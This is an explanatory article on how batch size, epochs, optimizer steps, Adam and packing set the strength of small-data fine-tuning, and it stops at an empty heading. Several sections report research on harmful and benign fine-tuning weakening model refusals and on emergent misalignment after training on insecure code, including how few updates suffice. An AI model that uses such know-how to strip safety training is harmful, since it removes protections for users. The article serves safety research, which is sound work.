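# How batch size, epochs and optimizer steps determine the strength of small-data fine-tuning

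## What are batch size, epochs and optimizer steps, and what is fine-tuning strength?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to teach it a task, a style or a body of knowledge. The set may contain ten examples or several thousand. People commonly give the length of a run in epochs, where one epoch is one pass through the whole set, but readers can't tell from the number of epochs alone how many times the training changed the model.

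In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained a series of models for one epoch on 5,400 examples of computer code. They used a batch size of 128, meaning that the software updated the model after every 128 examples, so one epoch took 43 updates. With a batch size of 16, it would have taken 338, so reporting only "one epoch" would not distinguish the two runs.

A batch size of 16 is realistic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used it to study the same phenomenon, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly more broadly. Its models also trained for one epoch, on 4,100 examples, which gives about 257 optimizer steps. That is six times as many as Schreiber and Goldstein's models received, from a smaller dataset.

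### How training changes a model

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training adjusts the weights so that the target answer becomes more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the weight change Δθ that minimises

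$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights and m for the number of examples. In example i, s is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), u is the user's message and a is the target answer. The quantity after the summation sign is the loss on one example. It is zero when the model gives the target answer a probability of 1, and it rises by about 0.69 each time that probability halves.

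The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Small changes to the weights in the direction opposite the gradient lower the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every change would be slow, so training software takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and changes the weights once. That change is called an optimizer step, or update. The optimizer is the rule that turns the averaged gradient into a change, and the learning rate scales the change.

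Batch size is the number of examples whose gradients are averaged for one optimizer step, counted across all devices. A machine without enough memory for 128 examples at once can process eight groups of 16, add up the gradients and then take one step. This is called gradient accumulation, and the batch size is still 128.

A batch holds only some of the examples, so its gradient differs from the gradient over the whole dataset by an amount called gradient noise. With randomly drawn batches, this noise is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*). Going from 16 examples to 128 cuts it by a factor of about 2.8. The larger batch gives fewer updates per epoch, each from a less noisy gradient, and the effect on the model depends on how the optimizer uses that gradient.

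### Adam

The usual optimizer for language models is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. At step t it performs these calculations separately for every weight:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1}$$

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1}$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

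The symbol g is the batch gradient for the weight θ, and α is the learning rate. The symbol m is a running average of recent gradients, including their signs, and v is a running average of their squares, which reflects their typical size. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients fade from the two averages, and Kingma and Ba's defaults are 0.9 and 0.999. In the third line, β₁ᵗ and β₂ᵗ are those rates raised to the power t, and the division corrects for both averages starting at zero. The small constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

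On the first step, after the correction, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so their ratio is plus or minus one and the weight moves by almost exactly α. A gradient a hundred times smaller would move the weight just as far. In plain gradient descent, where the change is α times g, it would move the weight only a hundredth as far.

On later steps the ratio depends on how consistent successive gradients are. If they keep the same sign and size, the weight keeps moving by about α per step. If they keep changing sign, they largely cancel in m but not in v, so the weight barely moves. Kingma and Ba describe α as an approximate bound on each step. They make an exception for a weight whose gradient has been zero until the current step, which can move by about 3.2α at the default settings.

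Scaling every gradient in a run by the same factor doesn't change the size of the steps, but in a short run, steps do get smaller if the gradients shrink partway through. Over 43 steps at the default β₂, v̂ is close to a plain average of all the squared gradients so far, so large early gradients keep the later steps smaller.

With Adam, batch size thus sets the number of steps in an epoch and, through gradient noise, affects how consistent successive gradients are. Because of this second effect, theorists derived a square-root rule for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes.

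*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW, the variant of Adam that most current work uses. At each step, AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, without dividing that shrinkage by √v̂. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the shrinkage per step as the learning rate times a decay setting, which is often 0.01. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, that is one part in a million per step, or less than 0.03% over 257 steps, so AdamW and Adam behave almost alike in runs of this length.

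Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's weights. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. A fixed multiplier scales that product and is another setting that an epoch count doesn't reflect. Hu and colleagues note that under Adam, tuning this multiplier is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate.

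### Four measures of strength

Fine-tuning strength is how far a run changes a model. Researchers measure it in at least four ways.

The most direct measure of fine-tuning strength is the distance between the original and final weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. This requires access to the weights but no test questions.

A second measure compares outputs. For a prompt x, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model π₀ to the fine-tuned model π is

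$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over possible outputs y. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the original model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning makes it even odds. Treating those as the only two outputs, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Researchers average it over a set of prompts, and the result depends on which prompts they choose.

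The third is the loss the model reaches on the training task. It measures how well the model has fitted the examples, and the training software records it anyway.

The last measure is behaviour on a safety test, usually reported as the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues used a similar measure. They gave each model 330 prohibited requests, had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and reported the share that scored 5.

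### Why the measures disagree

Outputs are far more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, so two models whose weights have changed by the same amount can behave quite differently. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this on a small image network. The network was trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd, and the paper measured how much worse it became at the clothing task. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58%. Some models forgot nothing despite large weight changes, and others forgot a lot after small ones.

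A safety-related comparison supports the same conclusion. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers six fine-tuned versions of one base model, with the weight change in each scaled up or down by a factor. The six failure rates follow different curves when plotted against that factor, but roughly coincide when plotted against KL divergence, over about a ten-thousandfold range of failure rates. The direction of the weight change may be part of the explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) traces safety loss under harmless training data to a cumulative drift of the weights towards particular unsafe directions, and argues that the size of a change alone cannot distinguish this drift from any other.

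KL divergence is the better guide on this evidence, but it isn't dependable. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, the 96% fell to 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other skills across its models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence often went with less forgetting on one of the two datasets, although each of those correlations comes from only six runs.

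Averaging over tokens can also hide changes that matter for safety. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compares, token by token, replies to unsafe prompts from models fine-tuned on telecommunications data and from base models that never had safety training. The replies differ strongly in the first few tokens and then converge quickly. A large change confined to three tokens will barely affect an average over three hundred, even if those three decide whether the model refuses.

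Training progress is a poor guide to safety behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout training and scored them on the task being learned (writing insecure code) and on a 240-prompt alignment test. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.07, or almost none. Between the task score and a truthfulness score, it was 0.62. Stopping every run at the same level of task skill would therefore have matched the runs fairly well on truthfulness but hardly at all on alignment.

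A safety test is also an imperfect measure of how far the model has moved. Qi and colleagues sampled at temperature zero, so the model always produced its most probable next token. A model whose probability of opening with a refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.60 will still open with one, and the harmfulness rate may not change until a little more training makes another opening more probable. Test results can also change when the weights do not. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested one 1.7-billion-parameter model with its "thinking" mode on and off, and the share of unsafe final answers was 31.7% in one setting and 40.8% in the other.

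### Why safety researchers need to know the strength first

Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, such as general instructions or arithmetic problems, while harmful fine-tuning uses data that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that both can weaken a model's refusals, though benign fine-tuning does so less. The benign result has since attracted much follow-up work because it concerns people who mean no harm.

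In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples left attack success rates above 52%, even with examples picked because their gradients conflicted least with safety. One epoch over 100 examples can mean anywhere from one update to 100, depending on the batch size, and the learning rate may differ tenfold between laboratories. A reader needs to know both settings before deciding how much of the damage to safety training to attribute to the examples.

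Earlier studies concluded that ordinary users who fine-tune a model for a specific task are unlikely to make it harmful by accident. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retested this with three models, seven tasks and two learning rates, 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴. The higher rate substantially widened the gap between attack success before and after fine-tuning, for all three models and on most tasks. It also tended to improve accuracy on the task, which gives ordinary users a reason to choose it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used cautious learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

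Experimenters cannot always choose all of these settings. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023, the number of epochs was the only one they could control.

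## How many updates does a small-data run make?

The number of optimizer steps in a fine-tuning run depends on the dataset size, batch size and number of epochs. It also depends on how the software rounds, which hardly matters for large datasets but can double or halve the number of steps for very small ones.

Training software usually doesn't ask for the batch size directly. Users set the number of examples that each device processes in one pass (b) and the number of accumulated passes per step (a). With d devices working on different examples, the batch size is

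$$B = b \times a \times d$$

Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source training library, gives a sample setup that accumulates 4 passes of 8 examples each, for a batch size of 32.

For N examples and E epochs, the number of steps S is then one of these:

$$S = E \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{B} \right\rceil \qquad \text{or} \qquad S = E \times \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B} \right\rfloor$$

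The first formula rounds N/B up to a whole number and applies when the software keeps the last, partly filled batch of each epoch. The second rounds down and applies when the software drops that batch. Hugging Face's main training program, *Trainer*, keeps it by default.

The table gives the number of steps in one epoch. Where the two formulas differ, the number in brackets is the count with partial batches dropped.

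| Examples | Batch size 1 | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 (1) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 100 | 100 | 13 (12) | 7 (6) | 1 (0) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 63 (62) | 8 (7) |
| 5,400 | 5,400 | 675 | 338 (337) | 43 (42) |

One epoch on 1,000 examples at batch size 128 makes fewer updates than one epoch on 10 examples at batch size 1. The total for a run is the number of updates per epoch times the number of epochs, so the effect of keeping or dropping partial batches grows with each epoch. For example, five epochs on 10 examples at batch size 8 make ten updates if the software keeps partial batches and five if it drops them.

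A partial batch still produces a full optimizer step. With 10 examples and a batch size of 8, the second step of each epoch uses only two examples, so each supplies half of that step's gradient instead of an eighth. Because the Trainer shuffles the data by default, the partial batch usually contains different examples each epoch.

If the software keeps partial batches, raising the batch size above the dataset size changes nothing. With ten examples, batch sizes of 16 and 128 both give one step per epoch, and each step computes the gradient from all ten examples, so there is no gradient noise. If the software drops partial batches, the run makes no steps at either batch size, however many epochs are set.

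### A run of five updates

In one of their harmful fine-tuning runs, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model with downloadable weights, on 10 examples for five epochs at a batch size of 10. Each batch held the whole dataset, so each epoch was one step. They pointed out that the run took only five steps, which were enough to weaken the model's refusals severely.

The runs on 10, 50 and 100 examples used the same batch size and number of epochs, so they took 5, 25 and 50 steps. The largest run had ten times as many examples as the smallest and ten times as many steps, so comparing them can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps. With the same number of epochs, batch sizes of 50 and 100 for the two larger sets would have kept all three runs at five steps.

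Another experiment, again with 10 examples and a batch size of 10, varied the number of epochs from 1 to 10. When one batch holds the whole dataset, each epoch is one optimizer step, so these runs made 1 to 10 updates.

The five-step figure applies only to Llama. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples for five epochs. That run took five steps if OpenAI's service put all 10 examples in one batch, and 50 if it used them one at a time.

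The benign runs on Llama used a batch size of 128 for one epoch. With those settings, a dataset needs nearly 6,300 examples to reach the 50 steps used in the run on 100 harmful examples.

### Settings that change the count

A paper's "batch size" may mean the number of examples per device or the total across all devices. The *SFT Trainer* in Hugging Face's TRL library, which runs supervised fine-tuning, defaults to 8 examples per device and three epochs. On 100 examples, those defaults give 39 steps with one GPU, 12 with four and 6 with eight. Moving an unchanged script from one GPU to eight therefore cuts the number of updates by a factor of about six.

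Extra GPUs don't always enlarge the batch. When several GPUs hold different parts of one model, they work on the same examples, and Hugging Face counts the group as one device. In the example above, eight GPUs in two groups of four give a batch size of 16 and 21 steps. The Trainer also has an option, off by default, that divides the stated batch among the devices instead of giving each device a full batch.

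By default, the Trainer gives every device an equal number of examples, so an epoch on a small dataset can use some examples twice. With 100 examples and four GPUs that each process 8 per step, the first three steps use 96. The fourth step needs 32 examples but only four are left, so the software repeats 28 from the start of the dataset. The epoch still takes four steps.

Memory limits can also change the number of updates. The Trainer has an option, off by default, to search for a batch size that fits into memory. If it reduces the batch size from 16 to 8, an epoch on 1,000 examples takes 125 steps instead of 63.

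Gradient accumulation adds another rounding at the end of each epoch when the number of passes isn't a multiple of the number accumulated per update. Libraries have handled the leftover passes differently. With 10 passes in an epoch and an update after every four, Colossal-AI's *colossalai.utils.gradient accumulation* makes two updates and skips the last two passes, while NVIDIA's *step scheduler* rounds up to three updates.

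The setting for keeping partial batches doesn't necessarily control this second rounding. In an undated forum thread, *Trainer seems to drop last incomplete batch*, a user described training on 60 examples with two GPUs, 2 examples per GPU and 8 accumulated passes, for a batch size of 32. The user had set the software to keep partial batches and expected two steps per epoch, but the log showed one. Sixty examples make 15 passes of four, and 15 divided by 8, rounded down, is one.

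SangbumChoi (2024), in *Mismatch with epoch when using gradient_accumulation*, reported the same rounding on a longer run. It had 140 images and was set to 24 epochs, with four GPUs processing 4 images each and gradients accumulated over two passes. Each epoch had nine passes, which made four steps after rounding down, so the Trainer set the total at 96 steps. Rounding up would have given 120. SangbumChoi found that training ended in about the 22nd epoch. A maintainer replied that all 24 epochs ran, but conceded that the calculation was "not super accurate".

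Rounding down could leave the smallest datasets with no steps. *fix ZeroDivisionError and epoch counting* (Yih-Dar, 2020) makes the Trainer round down but plan at least one step per epoch. More recently, Accelerate, the Hugging Face library that manages training across devices, takes a step at the end of the data even if gradient accumulation is incomplete, unless the user turns this off.

Hugging Face documents the formula for batch size but doesn't say how to round the number of steps when accumulation is incomplete. The most reliable count is therefore `global_step`, the number of optimizer steps so far, which the SFT Trainer records in the training log.

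Validation examples don't count toward training steps, but papers sometimes give only the size of the full dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples and held out another 600. Using all 6,000 would have given 47 steps instead of 43. They report both set sizes, so a reader can reproduce the count, although their analysis of saved checkpoints refers to 40 steps in total.

Packing can have a much larger effect. Fine-tuning examples are often short, and the software normally pads them to the length of the longest example in the batch, which wastes computation. With packing, the software joins several examples into one row of up to a fixed length, as Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes. The batch size is then the number of rows in a batch, not the number of examples.

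Take 1,000 examples that average 256 tokens and rows of 1,024 tokens, the SFT Trainer's default maximum length. About four examples fit in each row, so the dataset shrinks to roughly 250 rows. At a batch size of 16, an epoch falls from 63 steps to about 16, and each step now averages over some 64 examples. NVIDIA's *Packed Sequences* tells users to correct for this by dividing the batch size by the average number of examples per row:

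$$n = \frac{\text{examples in the dataset}}{\text{packed rows}} \approx \frac{\text{row length}}{\text{average example length}}$$

Here n is 4, and a batch size of 4 rows brings the number of updates back to about 63. The SFT Trainer leaves packing off by default. A paper that reports a batch size with packing on also needs to report n, or readers can't work out how many examples each step used.

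Packing can raise the number of updates when examples are long. TRL's default packing method cuts off whatever exceeds the row length, but an alternative splits long examples into pieces and keeps all of them. For a hundred examples of 3,000 tokens each, the default makes 100 rows and the alternative makes 300. At a batch size of 16, an epoch then takes 7 steps with the default and 19 with the alternative.

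Mistakes in preparing the data can have similar effects. In another forum thread, *Why does 1 epoch = 3 steps only*, a user had about 2,500 rows and a batch size of 1, yet the SFT Trainer took three steps per epoch. The user's formatting function returned a single text per call. If each call received up to 1,000 rows, the 2,500 rows would have become three texts, which would explain the three steps. Three epochs then made nine updates instead of about 7,500.

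Setting a maximum number of steps overrides the number of epochs. The Hugging Face Trainer repeats a finite dataset until it reaches that maximum. At a batch size of 16 and a maximum of 100 steps, 100 examples get about 14 epochs, while 5,400 examples get less than a third of one, although the configuration file may list three epochs in both cases. The Hugging Face SFT Trainer requires users to set a maximum for a streamed dataset of unknown length.

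The word "step" is ambiguous. A reply in the thread *Explicitly set number of training steps using Trainer* explains that the maximum number of steps counts updates to the model, so 100 steps take 400 passes when gradients are accumulated over four passes. But Hugging Face's description of the accumulation setting calls the individual passes "update steps". An appendix that lists 400 steps and accumulation over four passes could therefore mean 400 updates or 100.

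### How many steps to aim for

Thinking Machines advises users of its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to train for at least 100 steps, and says that 1,000 or more usually give the best results. It also recommends "smaller batch sizes like 128", depending on how long the user is willing to train (*Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, as of 31 December 2025).

At a batch size of 128, 100 steps process 12,800 examples, and 1,000 steps process 128,000. Few datasets in small-data fine-tuning research are that large, so a run that follows both recommendations has to repeat its data. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs used the suggested batch size but made less than half the suggested minimum number of updates.

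The next table shows how many complete epochs a run needs to reach 100 steps, assuming that the software keeps partial batches.

| Examples | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 8 | 15 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 5,400 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With 100 examples, it takes 100 epochs to make about 100 updates at a batch size of 128, but only 8 epochs at a batch size of 8. The run with the larger batch size therefore shows the model each example 100 times instead of 8.

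Thinking Machines described the findings behind its batch-size advice as preliminary and said it was not confident about them. The advice also concerns how well a model learns its task. A run of fewer than 100 steps can still change the rest of the model's behaviour, as Qi and colleagues' five-step run did.

Other Hugging Face advice favors smaller batches, at least for LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret*, its guide to reproducing research by Thinking Machines, passes on a recommendation to keep the batch size below 32, because the researchers found that LoRA sometimes tolerates large batches less well than full fine-tuning does. At a batch size of 32, 100 steps take 3,200 examples. The guide's sample script processes one example at a time and accumulates gradients over four passes, so 400 examples are enough for 100 steps in a single epoch.

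## How far do those updates move the model?

Adam's first update moves every weight by about one learning rate, so its total length is about the learning rate times the square root of the number of weights. For a model with ten billion trainable weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, that length is about 1. The data determine only the update's direction, through the sign of each weight's gradient. The number of steps therefore matters more under Adam than the size of the gradients.

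On a tiny dataset, Adam's first step can be far longer than that of plain gradient descent. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on one labelled image per class. On three datasets, Adam's first update was between 82 and 213 times as long as plain gradient descent's. They then lowered Adam's learning rate until the two first updates had the same length. Over six datasets, with 1 to 16 images per class, this raised Adam's average accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above plain gradient descent's 74.9%, so the length of Adam's steps had caused most of the damage.

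### The first step on insecure code

The first optimizer step can affect behaviour on unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this effect when fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset on which other researchers first observed emergent misalignment. The control was the same code, presented as material for a security course.

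Nadaf computed the gradient of a 14-billion-parameter model over 64 examples and kept only the sign of each entry, which gives the direction of Adam's first step. Nadaf then calculated how fast a step in that direction would change a misalignment score. The score is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, computed for each question in a set unrelated to code.

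In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first step on insecure code raised the score faster than the first step on the educational version, but the gap was only about 7% of the effect they shared. The first step on harmless chat data pointed even more strongly towards misaligned answers. Its average cosine with the direction that raises the score was 0.024, compared with 0.019 for insecure code and about 0.000003 for a random direction. (A cosine of 1 means identical directions, and 0 means unrelated ones.) Nadaf did not establish why every dataset of real text shares this tendency.

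Nadaf then trained on each dataset and measured the score again at six points, up to step 375. The prompt groups that the first step predicted would move most did tend to move most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The slope of that relationship was 1.57×10⁻⁶ at step 20 and 1.60×10⁻⁶ at step 375, so nearly nineteen times as many steps added almost nothing to the part of the change that the first step predicted. But the measurement did not predict which dataset would do more harm. A judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2% of free answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

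### Movement over one epoch

After the first step, gradient noise affects how far a weight moves. Take a single weight, and suppose that its gradient has mean g and variance s² across examples. The average over a batch of B examples then has mean g and variance s²/B, so its square is g² + s²/B on average. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, which is close to g, by the square root of a running average of its square. With a learning rate of α, the expected movement per step is therefore

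$$\text{movement per step} \approx \alpha\,\frac{|g|}{\sqrt{g^2 + s^2/B}}$$

Malladi and colleagues derive this for a simplified loss whose average gradient never changes. *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) had already split Adam's update into the sign of the averaged gradient and the same shrinking factor. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) shows that the relationship holds exactly at every step, with Adam's running estimates in place of g and s²/B, when both running averages use the same decay rate. Kingma and Ba considered the shrinkage desirable because a noisy gradient leaves more doubt about the right direction.

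An epoch on N examples has N/B steps, which gives

$$\text{movement per epoch} \approx \alpha\,\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{|g|}{\sqrt{g^2 + s^2/B}}$$

If noise dominates, so that s²/B is much larger than g², this simplifies to αN|g|/(s√B). Making the batch four times as large cuts the number of steps by three quarters but doubles the length of each, so the weight moves half as far. If the shared gradient g dominates, every step has the full length α, and the total is αN/B. A batch four times as large then moves the weight a quarter as far. At a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of epochs, movement therefore shrinks as B grows, at a rate between 1/√B and 1/B.

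For example, let N be 100 and s²/g² be 50. At a batch size of 10, the weight moves 1/√(1 + 5) ≈ 0.41 learning rates in each of ten steps, for a total of 4.1. At a batch size of 100, it moves 1/√(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.82 learning rates in a single step, which is a fifth as far.

The next table shows how far the model moves in one epoch on 1,024 examples at different noise levels, in multiples of the learning rate. The epoch takes 128 steps at a batch size of 8 and 8 steps at a batch size of 128.

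| s²/g² | Batch size 8 | Batch size 128 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 8.0 | 15 |
| 50 | 48 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 4 |

The sixteenfold change in batch size alters how far a weight moves by a factor of 15 when the examples push it in the same direction, but only by a factor of 4 when its gradient is very noisy.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a weight's average drift, but noise also moves the weight randomly around that average. In Malladi and colleagues' noise-dominated case, the typical size of this random movement is the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. In the worked example, noise adds about 2.9 learning rates of random movement to the drift of 4.1 at a batch size of 10, and about 0.6 to the drift of 0.82 at a batch size of 100. Even a weight with no shared gradient would move randomly, so the total distance between the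 original and final weights partly measures noise.

These figures assume that each batch is an independent random draw, but in practice training software goes through the dataset without repeating examples within an epoch. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, note that the noise variance is then proportional to 1/B − 1/N instead of 1/B. The difference is small for a large dataset, but at a batch size of 100 the example's single batch contains all the data. If g is the average gradient over those 100 examples, there is no noise, and the weight moves by one full learning rate instead of 0.82. At a batch size of 10, the total movement becomes 4.3 learning rates, so the ratio between the two runs is 4.3 instead of 5.

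Very short runs depart from the formula in another way. On the first step, Adam has only one gradient to average, so noise can reverse the step's direction but can't shorten it. Balles and Hennig give the probability that a noisy gradient has the right sign, assuming normally distributed noise. For the weight in the example, with independent draws, this probability is 67% at a batch size of 10 and 92% at a batch size of 100. The expected movement in the right direction is therefore 0.35 learning rates at the smaller batch size and 0.84 at the larger, close to the formula's 0.41 and 0.82. *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the sign of the gradient. In its approximation, too, movement per step grows with the square root of the batch size and then levels off at one learning rate.

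The formula also treats g and s² as constant, although both change as the model learns and differ from weight to weight. The differences between weights may matter less than one might expect. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that training went about as well when Adam's shrinking factors were shuffled at random among the weights. With LoRA, the formula describes the entries of the two thin matrices, but the change to the model depends on the product of those matrices.

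### How noisy are fine-tuning gradients?

The ratio s²/g² is itself a batch size, the one at which noise and shared gradient are equally large for a given weight. McCandlish and colleagues defined the equivalent for a whole model, the gradient noise scale:

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

Both sums run over all the weights. McCandlish and colleagues used the noise scale to predict the largest useful batch size. When the batch size is well below the noise scale, doubling it nearly halves the number of steps needed, but when it is well above, doubling it mostly wastes computation. Across eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, the predictions were correct to within about an order of magnitude.

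*Critical Batch Size Revisited* argues that gradient noise can stand in for the largest useful batch size only under strong assumptions. The movement formula doesn't need those assumptions, but it needs the ratio for each weight. A model-wide noise scale can hide large differences between weights, because a few weights with strong shared gradients can make up most of its denominator while the rest are far noisier.

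Researchers measure the noise scale by comparing the squared length of the gradient at two batch sizes. Noise adds more to the length at the smaller batch size, so the difference shows how much noise there is. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a measurement with batch sizes of 1 and 64, averaged over 4,096 batches, which comes to about 262,000 examples at the larger size. A dataset of 100 examples is too small for this, but researchers can instead compute all 100 gradients separately and obtain g and s² for every weight.

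The largest set of measurements comes from training models from scratch. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded the noise scale in 433 runs on language, image classification and image generation. In the language models, which were trained on general web text, it reached about a million tokens, or about 3,900 examples of 256 tokens each. If fine-tuning gradients were as noisy, nearly every small-data run would be in the noise-dominated regime. But Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale varied almost tenfold with the learning rate for the same model, data and batch size, so it isn't a fixed property of a dataset.

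*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) reports a much smaller figure. It measures the gradient along one random direction in weight space, and finds that noise and signal are equally large at a batch size between 128 and 256. By that figure, noise would clearly outweigh signal at a batch size of 16, while a batch size of 128 would be close to the point where the two are equal.

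*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) derives the expected noise scale at the start of LoRA fine-tuning in a simplified model. It is rN/(r − 2), where r is the LoRA rank and N is the number of examples. At a rank of 128, this is almost exactly N, so noise would be substantial at any batch size much smaller than the dataset. But the model labels random inputs +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the input, so the examples have no shared pattern to learn and their average gradient shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Real fine-tuning examples usually do share a pattern, so the result is better read as an extreme case than as an estimate.

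None of these works measured the noise scale on the small, narrow datasets that safety researchers often use, but there is good reason to expect it to be lower there. Suppose that every example pairs a different harmful request with an answer that begins by agreeing to help. All the examples make an agreeable opening more probable, so their gradients are largely similar on the weights that control the opening, and g is large compared with s. With s²/g² at 1 instead of 50, the earlier example gives 9.5 learning rates at a batch size of 10 and 1.0 at a batch size of 100, close to the tenfold difference that the 1/B rule predicts. McCandlish and colleagues likewise expected the noise scale to be larger for more complex tasks.

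Small datasets also have less noise because each batch contains a larger share of the data. Qi and colleagues' full-batch runs on 10 harmful examples had no noise.

The noise scale may grow later in a run, since McCandlish and colleagues found that it rises as the loss falls. This could happen on a narrow dataset because the shared gradient shrinks once the model has learned what the examples have in common, and what remains reflects the details of individual examples. Later epochs would then move away from the 1/B end.

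If narrow data do have less noise, batch size could distort comparisons between harmful and benign fine-tuning. In the table above, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 cuts movement by a factor of 15 for the least noisy weight and 4 for the noisiest. A larger batch could therefore weaken a run on narrow harmful data much more than a run on varied benign data, even if both runs use the same number of examples, epochs and steps. This is a prediction from the formula, and testing it would require measuring the noise ratios for both datasets.

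### The learning-rate sum

Without such measurements, a reader can still calculate an upper limit from the settings that a paper reports. Each Adam step moves a weight by at most about one learning rate, so the total movement can't be much more than the learning rates of all the steps added together:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{S} \alpha_t$$

This is the learning-rate sum. With a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it is 0.0043 for a run of 43 steps and 0.0257 for a run of 257. Many runs instead lower the learning rate steadily to zero, which roughly halves the sum. Two papers that report the same peak learning rate and number of steps can therefore have sums that differ by a factor of about two. The ceiling is approximate because of the exception Kingma and Ba noted for weights whose gradients are almost always zero.

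The sum is only a ceiling on how far a weight can move, and noise makes many weights move much less. In the worked example, raising the batch size from 10 to 100 cuts the sum from ten learning rates to one, but the expected movement falls only fivefold. The noisiest weight in the table takes 128 steps at a batch size of 8 but moves only 5.1 learning rates, or 4% of the sum. The sum is close to the actual movement when the examples push the weight in the same direction throughout the run.

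Rounding can prevent a weight from moving at all. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.02 would still be 0.02 after 1,000 steps, even though the learning-rate sum would be 0.01, half the size of the weight.

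This happened in the first experiments for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026), where between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. When Altaf repeated the runs with the weights stored in a 32-bit format, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Readers therefore need to know the precision as well as the learning rate and the number of steps, at least for full fine-tuning with a low learning rate.

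### Adam's memory in short runs

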